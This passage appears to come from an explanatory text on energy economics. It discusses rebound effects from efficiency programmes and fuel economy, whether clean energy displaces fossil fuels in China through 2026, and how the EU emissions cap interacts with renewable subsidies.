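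The model also treats biofuel as carbon-free, so it can't show whether corn ethanol lowers total emissions. And it underestimated North American oil production in 2015 by 5 million barrels a day, more than ten times the effect it predicts for the mandates. That error doesn't necessarily change the difference between a world with mandates and one without, but there is little reason to trust the exact figures.

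## Energy efficiency and rebound, from household appliances to whole economies

Subsidised ethanol made fuel cheaper, so drivers used more of it. A more efficient machine has a similar effect, because it makes an hour of cooling or a kilometre of driving cheaper. Between 2009 and 2012, Mexico's government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with more efficient ones. In *Cash for Coolers*, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) used electricity bills to measure how much energy this saved.

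### Mexico's appliance programme

The government paid most participating households about $80 or $140 towards a new appliance and also offered cheap loans. The larger payment went to households that used little electricity. The old appliance had to be at least ten years old and still working. The shop took it away when it delivered the new one, and a recycling centre dismantled it so that nobody else could use it. The new model had to beat Mexico's efficiency standard by at least 5 percent.

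The World Bank and the consultancy McKinsey had predicted that such replacements would pay for themselves, even without counting the benefit to the climate. An earlier version of the study, *The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2012), compares the World Bank's forecast with what happened. The economists had billing records for more than 25 million customers. In their most careful comparison, they matched each participating household with a nearby non-participating one that had used a similar amount of electricity.

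| | Refrigerators | Air conditioners |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast change in electricity use per year | −481 kWh | −1,200 kWh |
| Measured change per year | −134 kWh | +92 kWh |
| Share of the forecast saving lost | 72% | 108% |

The published article reports a refrigerator saving of 8 percent of a household's electricity use, about a quarter of the forecast. If the whole shortfall were rebound, the rebound for refrigerators would be 72 percent, and air conditioners would have backfired. But the rebound formula compares the actual saving with an expected one, so an error in the forecast looks the same as a change in behaviour.

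Refrigerators show how large the forecasting error can be. Most households leave them running day and night, so they can't use them much more when electricity costs fall. Some people chose bigger models or ones with more features. Each additional cubic foot uses about 10 kWh a year, and an ice dispenser in the door uses about 80. A household that bought a refrigerator two cubic feet larger, the most the rules allowed, and added an ice dispenser would use about 100 kWh more, which is less than a third of the 347 kWh shortfall.

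Much of the rest probably comes from the old refrigerators. Davis and colleagues suspect that shops accepted some that no longer worked properly, and replacing a broken refrigerator saves no electricity. Owners reported an average age of 13 years, and only a tenth of the refrigerators were 20 or older. The payment rules also discouraged replacing very wasteful refrigerators, because households that had one often used too much electricity to qualify for the larger payment.

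Another forecast, by Arroyo-Cabañas and colleagues, was that replacing older Mexican refrigerators would save 315 kWh a year. Measured against that forecast, the shortfall is 57 percent instead of 72, even though the households behaved the same way.

Owners have more choice over how much they use an air conditioner, so a family that could afford to cool its home only on the hottest days may do so on many more once the machine is cheaper to run. The bills fit this explanation, since replacing an air conditioner barely changed electricity use in winter but added about 15 kWh a month from May to October. However, the new machines were also quieter and easier to control, which would encourage use even if running costs had not changed. Households that replaced a broken air conditioner would also use more electricity. The study can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that efficiency alone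 made electricity use rise.

Gillingham and colleagues therefore distinguish between the effect of greater efficiency alone and the effect of a policy that also changes a product's price, size or quality. The Mexican study measures the policy's effect. In an earlier experiment by Davis, households received efficient washing machines that were also larger and gentler on clothes. For each 1 percent fall in the cost of washing, they washed about 0.06 percent more, a rebound of about 6 percent.

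Two American studies of insulation and similar improvements in low-income homes also found smaller savings than engineers had predicted. Slides from the National Socio-Environmental Synthesis Center (2016) put the savings at about 80 percent of the prediction in one study and 40 percent in the other.

Whatever the cause of the shortfall, taxpayers got little for their money. The Mexican programme cost more than $500 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, while Davis and colleagues valued the damage from a ton at about $20. They assumed that the programme brought replacements forward by five years. If it brought them forward by ten, the cost would still be $281 per ton.

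### Fuel economy and driving

Researchers can measure rebound in cars without relying on an engineer's forecast. They look at how far people drive when the cost per kilometre changes. If F is the fuel a car burns in a year, f the fuel it needs per kilometre and D the distance driven, then

F = f × D

Suppose f falls by 1 percent and the price of fuel stays the same. Each kilometre then costs 1 percent less. Let ε be the percentage change in distance when the cost per kilometre rises by 1 percent, which economists call an elasticity. It is negative, because people drive less when driving costs more. For small changes,

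% change in F = (1 + ε) × % change in f

Without any response, fuel use would fall by the full 1 percent. The direct rebound, which counts only the additional use of the improved product, is therefore

1 − (1 + ε) = −ε

For example, a driver covers 15,000 km a year in a car that uses 8 litres per 100 km, and petrol costs $1.50 a litre. The car burns 1,200 litres a year, and the fuel for each kilometre costs 12 cents. A new model uses 7.2 litres per 100 km, which would save 120 litres a year over the same distance. But a kilometre now costs only 10.8 cents, and if ε is −0.2, the driver covers 15,300 km. The new car then burns about 1,102 litres, 98 fewer than the old one. The rebound is 18 percent, slightly below the 20 percent that the formula gives for a very small change.

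Gillingham and colleagues collected the estimates they considered most reliable. Four of them concern distance driven:

| Place and period | Elasticity of distance driven | Implied direct rebound |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997–2001 | −0.045 | about 5% |
| Canada, 1990–2004 | −0.08 | 8% |
| California, new cars, 2001–2009 | −0.23 | 23% |
| Germany, 1997–2009 | −0.458 | 46% |

Germans may respond more because they pay more for petrol and have better public transport. In the reviewed studies of petrol, driving and household electricity in rich countries, most estimates imply a direct rebound of 5 to 25 percent. Estimates for poorer countries are usually between 10 and 40 percent, but they are based on much weaker data.

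Some of these figures rely on the assumption that drivers respond to a more efficient engine as they would to cheaper petrol. They may respond less, since they see the price of petrol every time they fill up but rarely work out what a kilometre costs. One study found a weaker response to fuel economy, another found no difference, and a third found a stronger response, perhaps because drivers expect gains in fuel economy to last. Most of the estimates also cover only the first few years, before people have had much time to move further from work.

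Studies of how far people drive also miss carmakers' use of better engines to build more powerful cars. Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019), in *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, cite research showing that the fuel economy of American cars improved by only 6.5 percent over recent decades, while horsepower rose by 80 percent and weight by 12 percent. Buyers got much of the benefit of better engines as more power and weight instead of lower fuel use.

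Drivers also spend the money they have left over, about $148 a year in the example. Most of the recent studies reviewed by Gillingham and colleagues find that this spending offsets another 5 to 15 percent of the energy saved. Together with the additional driving, this usually brings the consumer rebound to between 20 and 40 percent.

### Jevons and the Khazzoom–Brookes claim

These figures are far from backfire. *The rebound effect is overplayed* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2013) traces that idea to Jevons's book *The Coal Question*. Jevons was writing about industry, where cheaper energy can make a whole economy grow. One of his examples was Scotland, where ironworks had cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

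Jevons thought efficiency had caused the increase by making iron cheap. But railways, ships and factories were also creating new demand for iron, and some of this growth would have happened even with the old furnaces. To measure the rebound, Jevons would have needed to know how much coal Scotland would have burned without the improvement.

Around 1980, the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the idea. In 1992 Harry Saunders named it the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, which says that if energy prices don't change, efficiency gains will raise a country's energy use above what it would have been without them. Saunders showed that this could happen in a standard model of economic growth, in which firms combine energy with machines and labour.

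The result depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs with energy. Suppose machines need 1 percent less energy to do the same work, which makes that work 1 percent cheaper. If firms respond by using σ percent more of it to make the same amount of goods, then

rebound ≈ σ

This approximation works when energy is a small part of total costs. If σ is 0.5, half of the saving disappears. If σ is above 1, energy use rises even before the economy grows, and growth can cause backfire even when σ is somewhat below 1.

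Gillingham and colleagues object that the result depends largely on the choice of model. If firms must always combine inputs in fixed proportions, σ is zero and the rebound disappears. They expect σ to be fairly low because energy is useful only together with other things, such as a vehicle or a furnace. But estimates vary widely. One well-known model of environmental policy sets σ at 0.8, while two of the models behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) scenarios use values between 0.2 and 0.5.

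### Lower energy prices and faster growth

Efficiency also lowers the market price of energy, so other people buy more, as they do when biofuel enters the market. If d is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent, and s is the percentage by which supply falls, then the rebound through the price is roughly

d ÷ (d + s)

Suppose more efficient cars would cut world oil use by 10 million barrels a day at the old price. If d is 0.4 and s is 1, the lower price brings back about 2.9 million of those barrels, a rebound of 29 percent. If d is 0.6 and producers barely respond, with s at 0.2, the rebound is 75 percent. Gillingham and colleagues consider 20 to 30 percent most likely for oil, because they expect supply to respond strongly in the long run. This effect can't cause backfire by itself, because the price stays lower only if the world is using less oil.

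Faster growth has no such limit. An efficient steelworks can sell steel for less, which helps carmakers and builders expand. Energy-intensive industries may grow at the expense of less intensive ones. Inventions can also spread between industries. For example, engineers who have made aircraft lighter may help make lighter cars, which could either increase or reduce energy use. Gillingham and colleagues suggest testing values of 11 and 21 percent for the effect of growth, based on two simulations by Terry Barker and others, but they think the true figure is probably smaller.

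### What models of whole economies find

In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies that tried to measure all these effects together. They concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from greater efficiency.

Of these studies, 21 used computable general equilibrium models. Such a model is a set of equations for a country's industries, households and trade, which researchers adjust to match its national accounts. They run the model once as it is and once with, say, 5 percent better energy efficiency, then compare the fall in energy use with the fall expected if nobody changed their behaviour. The average rebound was 58 percent.

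Estimates of the rebound across the 21 studies ranged from about 12 percent to more than 200 percent when researchers varied their assumptions. One study found a rebound of about 30 percent when all British industries became 5 percent more efficient. In its model, the rebound for electricity rose from 21 to 47 percent when the researchers let the number of people willing to work increase with wages. A similar study of Scotland found a rebound of more than 130 percent, mainly because Scotland could sell much more electricity to England and Wales.

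Rebound can also weaken over time. When efficiency lowers energy prices, energy companies earn less and may invest less, which eventually raises prices again. This resembles the disinvestment effect in Kellogg's model of oil, though with rebound the fall in demand has already happened.

Nearly all of these models treat efficiency as free. Paying for a better boiler or motor leaves less money for other things, which reduces the rebound. The models also leave out the labour and materials that a new machine often saves along with energy, and these savings would make the rebound larger.

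The other 12 studies used various methods and had an average rebound of 71 percent, which deserves less weight than the 58 percent. The average includes one study's short-run estimate of 90 percent, although that study found a long-run rebound of −36 percent, meaning that energy use eventually fell by more than expected. Using the long-run figure lowers the average to about 60 percent. Another study's figure of 150 percent is itself an average of results for 40 countries and regions, which range from −2,716 to +636 percent.

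Brockway and colleagues put more trust in a simulation by Barker and others, which covered 20 world regions and the actual efficiency policies in an IEA scenario. It found a rebound of about 50 percent by 2030.

A rebound of this size would matter for climate plans. Since 1971, the energy needed for each dollar of world output has fallen by about 1.2 percent a year. Most of the scenarios that Brockway and colleagues examined require it to fall at least twice as fast in the 2020s, yet the models behind these scenarios include only some of the causes of rebound. The IEA's 2012 outlook assumed a rebound of just 10 percent.

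### Estimates from energy statistics

Bruns and colleagues tried to measure rebound with fewer modelling assumptions. They used US data on energy use, energy prices and gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. One dataset was monthly, from 1992 to 2016, and the other was quarterly, from 1973.

All three series affect each other, so it is hard to tell whether a fall in energy use came from better technology, a recession or higher prices. The researchers first predicted each month's figures from those of the previous three months. The difference between the actual and predicted figures was that month's surprise, which could combine the effects of several unexpected events, or "shocks".

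To separate the shocks, the researchers used independent component analysis, which can also pick out individual voices in a crowded room from several microphone recordings. It looks for combinations of the surprises that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and it works only if at most one shock follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). The researchers then chose the shock with the largest immediate effect on energy use and interpreted it as a change in energy efficiency.

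Bruns and colleagues tracked energy use after efficiency improved. They treated the immediate fall as the expected saving, and whatever remained of it later as the actual saving. In the American data, the initial saving had disappeared after about four years, so the rebound was around 100 percent. They concluded that encouraging innovations of this kind is unlikely to reduce energy use much in the long run.

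Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, extended the method to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, using monthly data from 2008 to 2019, and repeated it for the United States. The earlier study used only three data series, so some other event could have looked like a change in efficiency. Companies might also have known about a new technology before it appeared in the energy statistics. The new study therefore added 41 to 56 other economic series for each country, condensed into a few combined measures. After two years, the rebound ranged from 78 to 101 percent.

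Both studies find a rebound near 100 percent because energy use, after an unexplained fall, soon returned to almost where it would have been. They don't show how much of that return came from lower prices, additional spending or growth. The results also hold only if the unexplained falls came from improved efficiency. Any other temporary drop in energy use that the other data series can't explain, including an error in the statistics, would also fade and look like complete rebound. More data make such a mistake less likely, but neither study observed the adoption of a particular technology.

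Both groups of researchers acknowledge that their method misses any rebound that happens immediately. Suppose a new engine should cut fuel use by 1 percent, but carmakers put it in heavier cars and fuel use falls by only 0.75 percent in the first month. If the saving then settles at 0.5 percent, the true rebound is 50 percent, but the method gives 33 percent. The error shrinks as the true rebound approaches 100 percent. The method also excludes efficiency gains that come with broader improvements in productivity, because it counts those as shocks to GDP.

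Some historical evidence also suggests a large rebound. Arthur van Benthem found that developing countries use about as much energy for each dollar of output as rich countries did at similar incomes, even though today's appliances and vehicles are much more efficient. People in these countries seem to have adopted energy-intensive goods earlier in their development. But rich countries have also moved some of their heavy industry to poorer ones, which would raise energy use there regardless of efficiency.

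### The case against a rebound near 100 percent

Gillingham and colleagues do not expect the total rebound to exceed 60 percent in most cases, adding 30 percent for consumers' responses, 25 percent for lower energy prices and 5 percent for growth. This upper figure is almost the same as the average of the general equilibrium models in Brockway's review. They disagree more with the studies of energy statistics. If their first two numbers are about right, growth would have to contribute about 45 percent, rather than 5, for the total to reach 100.

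They wrote in 2015, before either of those studies, but their main objection still applies. Energy use and efficiency have both risen for more than a century, along with incomes and population. A reliable test would need two otherwise identical economies, only one of which became more efficient. Researchers can compare neighbouring households in Mexico, but they cannot observe a second United States without the new technology. Bruns and Berner tried to solve this problem with statistics, but their results are reliable only if they interpreted the shocks correctly.

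The two sides also partly measure different things. Bruns and colleagues study technology that reduces costs, which makes people richer as well as saving energy, but many policies require people to buy more expensive equipment. Gillingham and colleagues point out that a costly efficiency rule leaves households with less to spend and could produce a negative rebound. So a strict building code could still save energy even if the rebound from cost-reducing technology is 100 percent.

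They also argue that rebound is usually good for people. A family that runs its new air conditioner for longer does so because it values a cooler home more than the money. Society loses only if the pollution from the extra electricity does more harm than the cooling is worth. They therefore oppose policies that try to prevent rebound for its own sake.

This argument is strongest where people pay the full cost of the energy they use. In Mexico, the average household price of electricity was about half of what it cost to supply. A family might therefore run an air conditioner when the cooling was worth less to them than the electricity cost to supply, even before counting pollution. Where rebound is close to 100 percent, efficiency may still make people better off, but it does little for the climate unless the energy becomes cleaner.

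### What a carbon price or cap changes

Slides by Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list carbon taxes and higher efficiency targets among the possible responses to rebound. As Davis and colleagues explain, a subsidy for an efficient appliance affects only which appliance people buy, while a tax on the harm from energy use also affects how much they run it.

For the driver whose new car uses 7.2 litres per 100 km instead of 8, a carbon tax of about 17 cents a litre would raise the price of petrol to $1.67 and the cost of driving a kilometre back to 12 cents. The driver would then have no reason to drive more than the original 15,000 km, and the car would save the full 120 litres. The annual fuel bill would stay at $1,800, so the driver would have no savings to spend on a flight either. The government would collect $180. Some of the goods that it or its citizens bought with this money would take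 energy to produce, but a tax covering the whole economy would make the most polluting goods more expensive too.

The IEA similarly assumed higher fuel taxes in its 2019 Sustainable Development Scenario, to stop pump prices from falling as oil demand fell. These taxes remove the rebound from cheaper fuel, but a kilometre in a more efficient car still costs less, so drivers have some reason to travel further. To cancel that effect as well, the tax would have to raise the price of fuel above its old level.

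A carbon tax doesn't need to eliminate rebound. If the tax matches the damage from emissions, people who use more energy pay for the harm they cause, and the additional use that remains is worth more to them than its full cost. The tax falls only on energy that emits carbon, so it doesn't discourage a household from running an air conditioner on solar power.

Under a binding emissions cap, rebound affects the price of permits instead of total emissions. If factories become more efficient, they need fewer permits, and the price falls. If they then expand and use more energy, they need some of those permits again, and the price rises again. This holds only if the cap covers everything people might spend their savings on. If it covers power stations but not cars, a household that saves on electricity can spend the money on petrol.

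## China's solar, wind and electric cars

Cheap solar power could lead a whole country to use more energy, much as a more efficient machine can lead its owner to use more. If people use the new electricity in addition to coal power, emissions don't fall. China, the largest test of this, has no cap on its total emissions. It has more than 43 percent of the world's solar and wind capacity, according to REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026).

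### Industrial support without a cap

China's government supports clean technology partly to build a domestic industry. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 backs electric vehicles, new types of solar cell, energy storage and hydrogen. The plan's targets include 100 gigawatts of offshore wind power by 2030 and power lines that can carry 420 gigawatts from clean-energy bases in the west to provinces in the east. Patel (2026) notes in *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?* that clean energy produced more than a third of the country's economic growth in 2025.

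The plan contains two binding targets that bear on emissions. Non-fossil energy must rise from 21.7 percent of energy use to 25 percent by 2030. Carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP, must fall by 17 percent. Neither target limits the total, because

emissions = carbon intensity × GDP

If GDP grows by 5 percent a year, it will be 27.6 percent larger after five years. If intensity is 17 percent lower by then, emissions will have risen by almost 6 percent (0.83 × 1.276 = 1.059). Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), told Patel that the target allows emissions to rise by 3 to 6 percent.

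The government has also changed its calculation of carbon intensity to include emissions from industrial processes such as making cement. By the new method, intensity fell by 17.7 percent between 2021 and 2025. Myllyvirta had calculated a fall of only 12 percent.

Officials had said that a system limiting both carbon intensity and total emissions would take effect during this plan, but the plan gives no figure or date for a cap on total emissions. Myllyvirta thinks a cap may still appear before 2030. Liu (2026) reports in *What is in China's new five-year plan for climate change?* that a separate climate plan from July 2026 adds no major targets. That plan's target for industries in the carbon market is a 3 percent cut in emissions per unit of product rather than in total emissions.

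China has pledged that its emissions will peak before 2030 and fall to 7 to 10 percent below the peak by 2035. The pledge doesn't limit how high the peak may be, so China still had a technology-first policy in late 2026.

### Measuring displacement

Displacement is the amount of fossil energy no longer used for each unit of clean energy added:

displacement = (F₀ − F₁) ÷ N

N is the additional clean energy, F₁ is the fossil energy people actually use, and F₀ is the fossil energy they would have used without N. Nobody can observe F₀, so energy statistics alone can't show how much fossil energy N displaced.

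Suppose a country's electricity use rises by 100 units in a year and its clean generation rises by 60, so fossil generation rises by 40. These same statistics are consistent with a displacement of 1 or of zero. If electricity use would have risen by 100 without the new clean power, fossil generation would have risen by 100 too, and displacement is 1. But if the cheap new power itself attracted 60 units of the additional use, fossil generation would have risen by 40 even without it, and displacement is zero.

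The sociologist Richard York tried to estimate displacement by comparing many countries over time. York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, used data from up to 132 countries between 1960 and 2009. In simplified form, the regression was

F = βN + controls for GDP + country effect + year effect + error

where F is fossil energy per person and N is non-fossil energy per person. The country effect removes lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect removes changes that affect every country, such as world energy prices. If clean energy replaced fossil energy one for one, β would be −1. If it simply came on top, β would be 0.

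| What the model explains | β with GDP controls | β with further controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil electricity | −0.089 | −0.079 |
| All fossil energy | −0.128 | −0.219 |

York also controlled for urbanisation, the size of the manufacturing sector and the population's age structure. A coefficient of −0.089 means a country had to generate about 11 kWh of clean electricity to displace 1 kWh from fossil fuels. York concluded that a carbon tax or another direct restriction would probably reduce fossil fuel use much more effectively than clean energy alone.

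These estimates are weak evidence about solar and wind power, because dams and nuclear plants produced nearly all the non-fossil electricity in the data. Renewables other than hydropower supplied less than 4 percent of it. Their coefficient was 0.048, not significantly different from zero, and York wrote that their effect was hard to assess with confidence.

The method may also underestimate displacement. A country that opens aluminium smelters needs much more electricity than its GDP would suggest, and it may build both dams and coal plants to supply them. Clean and fossil generation then rise together even if every dam replaces a coal plant that would otherwise have been built. York's controls remove some of this effect, but controlling for the size of the manufacturing sector doesn't account for how much electricity its factories need.

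Renewables have also become cheaper since 2009, and they are now the cheapest source of electricity in most of the world, as Genovese (2026) notes in *Climate Action and Energy Transitions*. A solar farm has no fuel costs, so once built it can undercut a coal plant whenever the sun shines. York found no significant change in displacement from one decade to the next, but those decades all preceded cheap solar power. Cheap electricity can also attract new users, so a lower cost doesn't guarantee higher displacement.

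*Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, a later study with data from 1960 to 2021, still found that alternatives only partly displaced fossil fuels worldwide. Most of its data also predate cheap solar power.

### When fossil generation falls

Fossil generation falls in a given year only if clean generation grows by more than electricity demand. The table shows the changes from 2024 to 2025 in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours.

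| | World | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | +849 | +520 |
| Clean generation | +887 | about +576 |
| Fossil generation | −38 | −56 |

The world figures and the fall in China's fossil generation come from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), the annual report of the energy think tank Ember. China's demand growth comes from Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*. The figure for China's clean generation is the sum of 520 and 56, and it is approximate because the two sources may count electricity slightly differently.

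The same condition works with percentages. If clean sources supply a share c of electricity, and demand grows by d percent, then clean generation must grow by more than

d ÷ c

percent. Clean sources supplied about 38 percent of China's electricity in 2024, and demand grew by about 5 percent in 2025. Clean generation therefore had to grow by more than 13 percent, and it grew by roughly 15. By 2025 the clean share had reached 42 percent, so the same growth in demand would now require only about 12 percent.

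China's fossil generation fell in 2025 even though electricity demand was growing quickly. Coal generation fell by 71 TWh, while generation from other fossil fuels rose by about 15 TWh (Ember, *China*, 2026). Fossil generation had last fallen in 2015, when demand grew by only 0.5 percent (SolarQuarter, 2026). In 2024 it still rose, because growth in clean generation covered only 84 percent of the growth in demand, according to Ember's *China Energy Transition Review 2025* (2025).

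### China in 2026

China's coal power recovered in the first half of 2026, rising 3.4 percent from a year earlier, according to CREA's *Built for backup, contracted to run*. China had added plenty of wind and solar capacity, and demand was growing more slowly, but grid operators curtailed (turned off or held back) more of the new plants' output.

Government support for coal was part of the reason. In those six months China opened 30 gigawatts of new coal plants and retired only 2.7. According to *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026), this new capacity and a power market that favours coal limited how much coal generation the new wind and solar plants displaced. Displacement can therefore be low even if clean power attracts no new demand.

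The position reversed in the third quarter, when generation from solar, wind and nuclear plants rose by 110 TWh from a year earlier, more than twice the growth in demand. Curtailment also fell, and coal power dropped by 3.3 percent. These figures come from *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026), which also estimates that China's total emissions fell by 3.1 percent in the third quarter and by 0.5 percent over the first nine months of the year.

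Myllyvirta describes China's emissions as flat or falling since March 2024. The annual count by the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, instead shows low growth in the two years before 2026 (*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, 2026). It projects that emissions will fall by 0.9 percent in 2026, although coal emissions will rise by 0.3 percent.

Power stations account for only some of these changes. China is building less, so it needs less cement and steel, and emissions from both have fallen. Factories that turn coal into chemicals have pushed emissions up, although growth in their coal use slowed from 15 percent in 2025 to 8 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

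### The war and China's oil use

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz makes the oil figures for 2026 a poor test of electric cars. China's oil imports fell by 32 percent in the second quarter. Companies drew on their stocks, so the fall in use was smaller:

| Change from a year earlier | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All oil use | −9% | −4% |
| Oil use in transport | −16% | −9% |

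Electric vehicles contributed to the fall. They made up 67 percent of passenger car sales in September 2026 and half of heavy truck sales. In the first half of the year, they replaced more oil than the United Kingdom used in total. But Myllyvirta finds that electric vehicles and public transport can't account for the whole drop in the second quarter, which leaves changes in people's behaviour as the other explanation.

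The war also led people to drive the electric vehicles they already had more. In the second quarter, electric vehicles cut oil use by almost twice as much as the increase in their number would suggest. In the third quarter, their electricity use rose by 53 percent, much faster than the number on the road. A household or company with both kinds of vehicle can use the electric one when fuel is expensive, so some of the lost oil use could return when fuel becomes cheap again.

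The war did not cause China to return to coal. CREA found that domestic coal production and imports together fell by 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Coal power rose, but CREA does not attribute the rise to the disruption of gas shipments.

### World totals

World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by about 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's preliminary estimate. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the range as a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land-use changes, will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

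The expected fall in total fossil emissions comes from oil. The project expects oil emissions to drop by 1.9 percent, gas emissions to drop by 0.3 percent and coal emissions to rise by 0.6 percent. Oil produces about a third of fossil emissions, so its decline alone lowers the total by roughly 0.6 percent. Without it, the total would have risen slightly. The project's scientists think the drop in oil emissions is probably a short-term response to the war.

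The electricity figures for 2025 are more informative because they predate the war. Fossil generation fell by 56 TWh in China and 52 TWh in India but by only 38 TWh worldwide, so it rose by about 70 TWh in all other countries combined. India's fall was partly luck, since its dams produced a lot of power and demand grew less than usual.

Clean sources have not yet caught up with the growth in total energy demand, which includes fuel for vehicles, heating and industry. Low-emissions sources met nearly 60 percent of that growth in 2025, according to IEA findings reported by Modern Power Systems. Over the past decade, wind and solar power expanded fivefold, but the world's use of coal still grew by 6 percent, oil by 9 percent and gas by 21 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

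The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Half of these avoided emissions are in China. The estimate takes the growth in demand as given, so it does not test whether clean energy caused some of that growth.

### Chinese exports

China's factories also affect fuel use abroad. In *China's clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2 as Brazil*, Myllyvirta (2026) estimates that the solar panels, batteries, vehicles and other clean equipment China exports in 2026 will prevent about 450 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, nearly 2 percent of emissions outside China.

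Myllyvirta estimates that making the exported equipment caused 170 million tonnes of emissions in China in 2025, while using it avoids 370 million tonnes abroad each year. The exports therefore make up for their manufacturing emissions in about six months. Most of them went to new or growing markets, so they did not simply replace panels and cars made in other countries.

More than half of the emissions avoided over the equipment's lifetime will be in south and south-east Asia, where solar panels feed into grids that rely heavily on fossil fuels. But the calculation is based on the power sources that Myllyvirta expects the equipment to displace in each country, not on measured displacement.

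The evidence from Pakistan is more direct. Grid electricity prices rose by 155 percent in three years while solar panel prices halved, according to The Insider's *A quiet revolution*, so households and businesses bought panels without any climate policy requiring them to. Solar power's share of the country's electricity grew from 3 to 22 percent in four years, and the government cancelled shipments of liquefied natural gas due in 2026 and 2027 (IntelliNews' *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025*).

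Pakistan's solar panels replaced some imported gas. World gas use will fall by less than the cancelled shipments if the sellers find other buyers, which is the leakage problem again. Some of the solar power may also be new consumption by families who can now afford to run a fan all day. That would lower displacement but make those families better off.

### Whether clean supply caused energy use to rise

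China's electricity use and clean generation have grown together, but this doesn't show that clean generation caused the growth in use. As a rough check, if York's estimate of 0.089 had applied in 2025, China's additional 576 TWh of clean power would have displaced only about 51 TWh of fossil generation. The other 525 TWh would have been electricity that people used only because the clean power was available. Without the additional clean power, total demand would have fallen by about 5 TWh instead of rising by 520, in a year when the economy grew by 5 percent.

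That is hard to believe, so displacement in China was probably much higher than York's average, though not necessarily complete. If cheap clean power led people to use an extra 150 TWh, displacement would have been about 0.74. Finding the true figure would require evidence on how far new solar and wind plants lowered electricity prices and how much more electricity people used as a result.

Some of the growth in electricity use also replaced fuel that people used to burn directly. An electric car might need 18 kWh per 100 km, while a similar petrol car burns about 7 litres, which contain more than 60 kWh. Switching to electric cars therefore raises electricity demand but lowers total energy use. Between 2015 and 2023, China's electricity use grew by 65 percent, while the fossil fuel burned directly in its buildings, factories and vehicles fell by 1.7 percent. A study that covers only power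 stations will leave out the oil that electric cars replace.

Falling fossil fuel use also does not prove that clean energy is replacing it. In 2026, the war reduced China's oil use and the construction slump reduced emissions from cement and steel, and both would have happened without any new solar panels. The strongest evidence that clean energy has replaced fossil fuel in China is the fall in coal power in 2025, when electricity demand was growing quickly and oil was still passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

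## Renewable subsidies under the European Union's emissions cap

The European Union supports wind and solar power but, unlike China, legally caps emissions from the power stations they compete with. While that cap is fixed, clean energy support can neither raise nor lower the emissions the cap covers. In 2018 the EU made the size of the cap depend partly on how many permits firms save, which made it possible again for clean energy support to raise emissions.

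The cap is part of the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005. Power plants, factories and some airlines and shipping companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU auctions more than half of the allowances and gives the rest away. Firms can bank unused allowances for later years. An allowance cost about €79 on 17 July 2026, according to S&P Global. The number issued now falls each year by 4.3 percent of a fixed baseline. The EU designed the current rules to cut covered emissions to 62 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, and the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts the fall so far at more than 50 percent.

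### German wind farms under a fixed cap

In 2000 Germany began guaranteeing wind and solar producers a price for their electricity, usually for 20 years. Suppose that the EU issues 1,000 allowances, each covering one tonne of CO2, and that German coal plants use 50 of them. If subsidised wind farms replace the coal plants, the price of allowances falls until other firms buy the unused 50. A Polish power station may run for more hours, or a Spanish cement works may put off replacing its kiln. German statistics would show that wind power had completely replaced coal and cut emissions by 50 tonnes, but the sectors under the EU cap would still emit 1,000 tonnes in total.

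Economists call this the waterbed effect, because sitting on a waterbed moves the water without changing how much there is. Emissions can also move from one year to another. If nobody needs the 50 allowances now, firms can bank them and use them in ten years.

The subsidy still affects who emits. A coal plant needs about twice as many allowances as a gas plant to produce the same electricity, so a fall in the allowance price helps coal more than gas.

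Sinn argued that under the EU's cap, Germany's subsidies did nothing for the climate and only allowed more emissions elsewhere in Europe. Defenders of the subsidies reply that cheap renewables made tighter caps politically acceptable. The EU has since tightened the cap, but that doesn't show that cheap renewables were the reason.

### How the cap came to depend on banking

Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021), in *An endogenous emissions cap produces a green paradox*, explain why the EU changed the system. After 2008, an economic slowdown reduced demand for allowances, while credits from climate projects abroad added to the supply. Firms banked the surplus, and from 2012 an allowance cost less than €10. In 2015 the EU created the Market Stability Reserve, which would hold some allowances back and return them to the market when demand recovered. Because all of these allowances would eventually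 return to the market, total emissions would stay the same, and the price did not recover. In 2018 the EU decided to start cancelling part of the reserve in 2023.

The reserve works in yearly steps:

1. The Commission counts the allowances that firms have banked. At the end of 2025 they held about 1,023 million.
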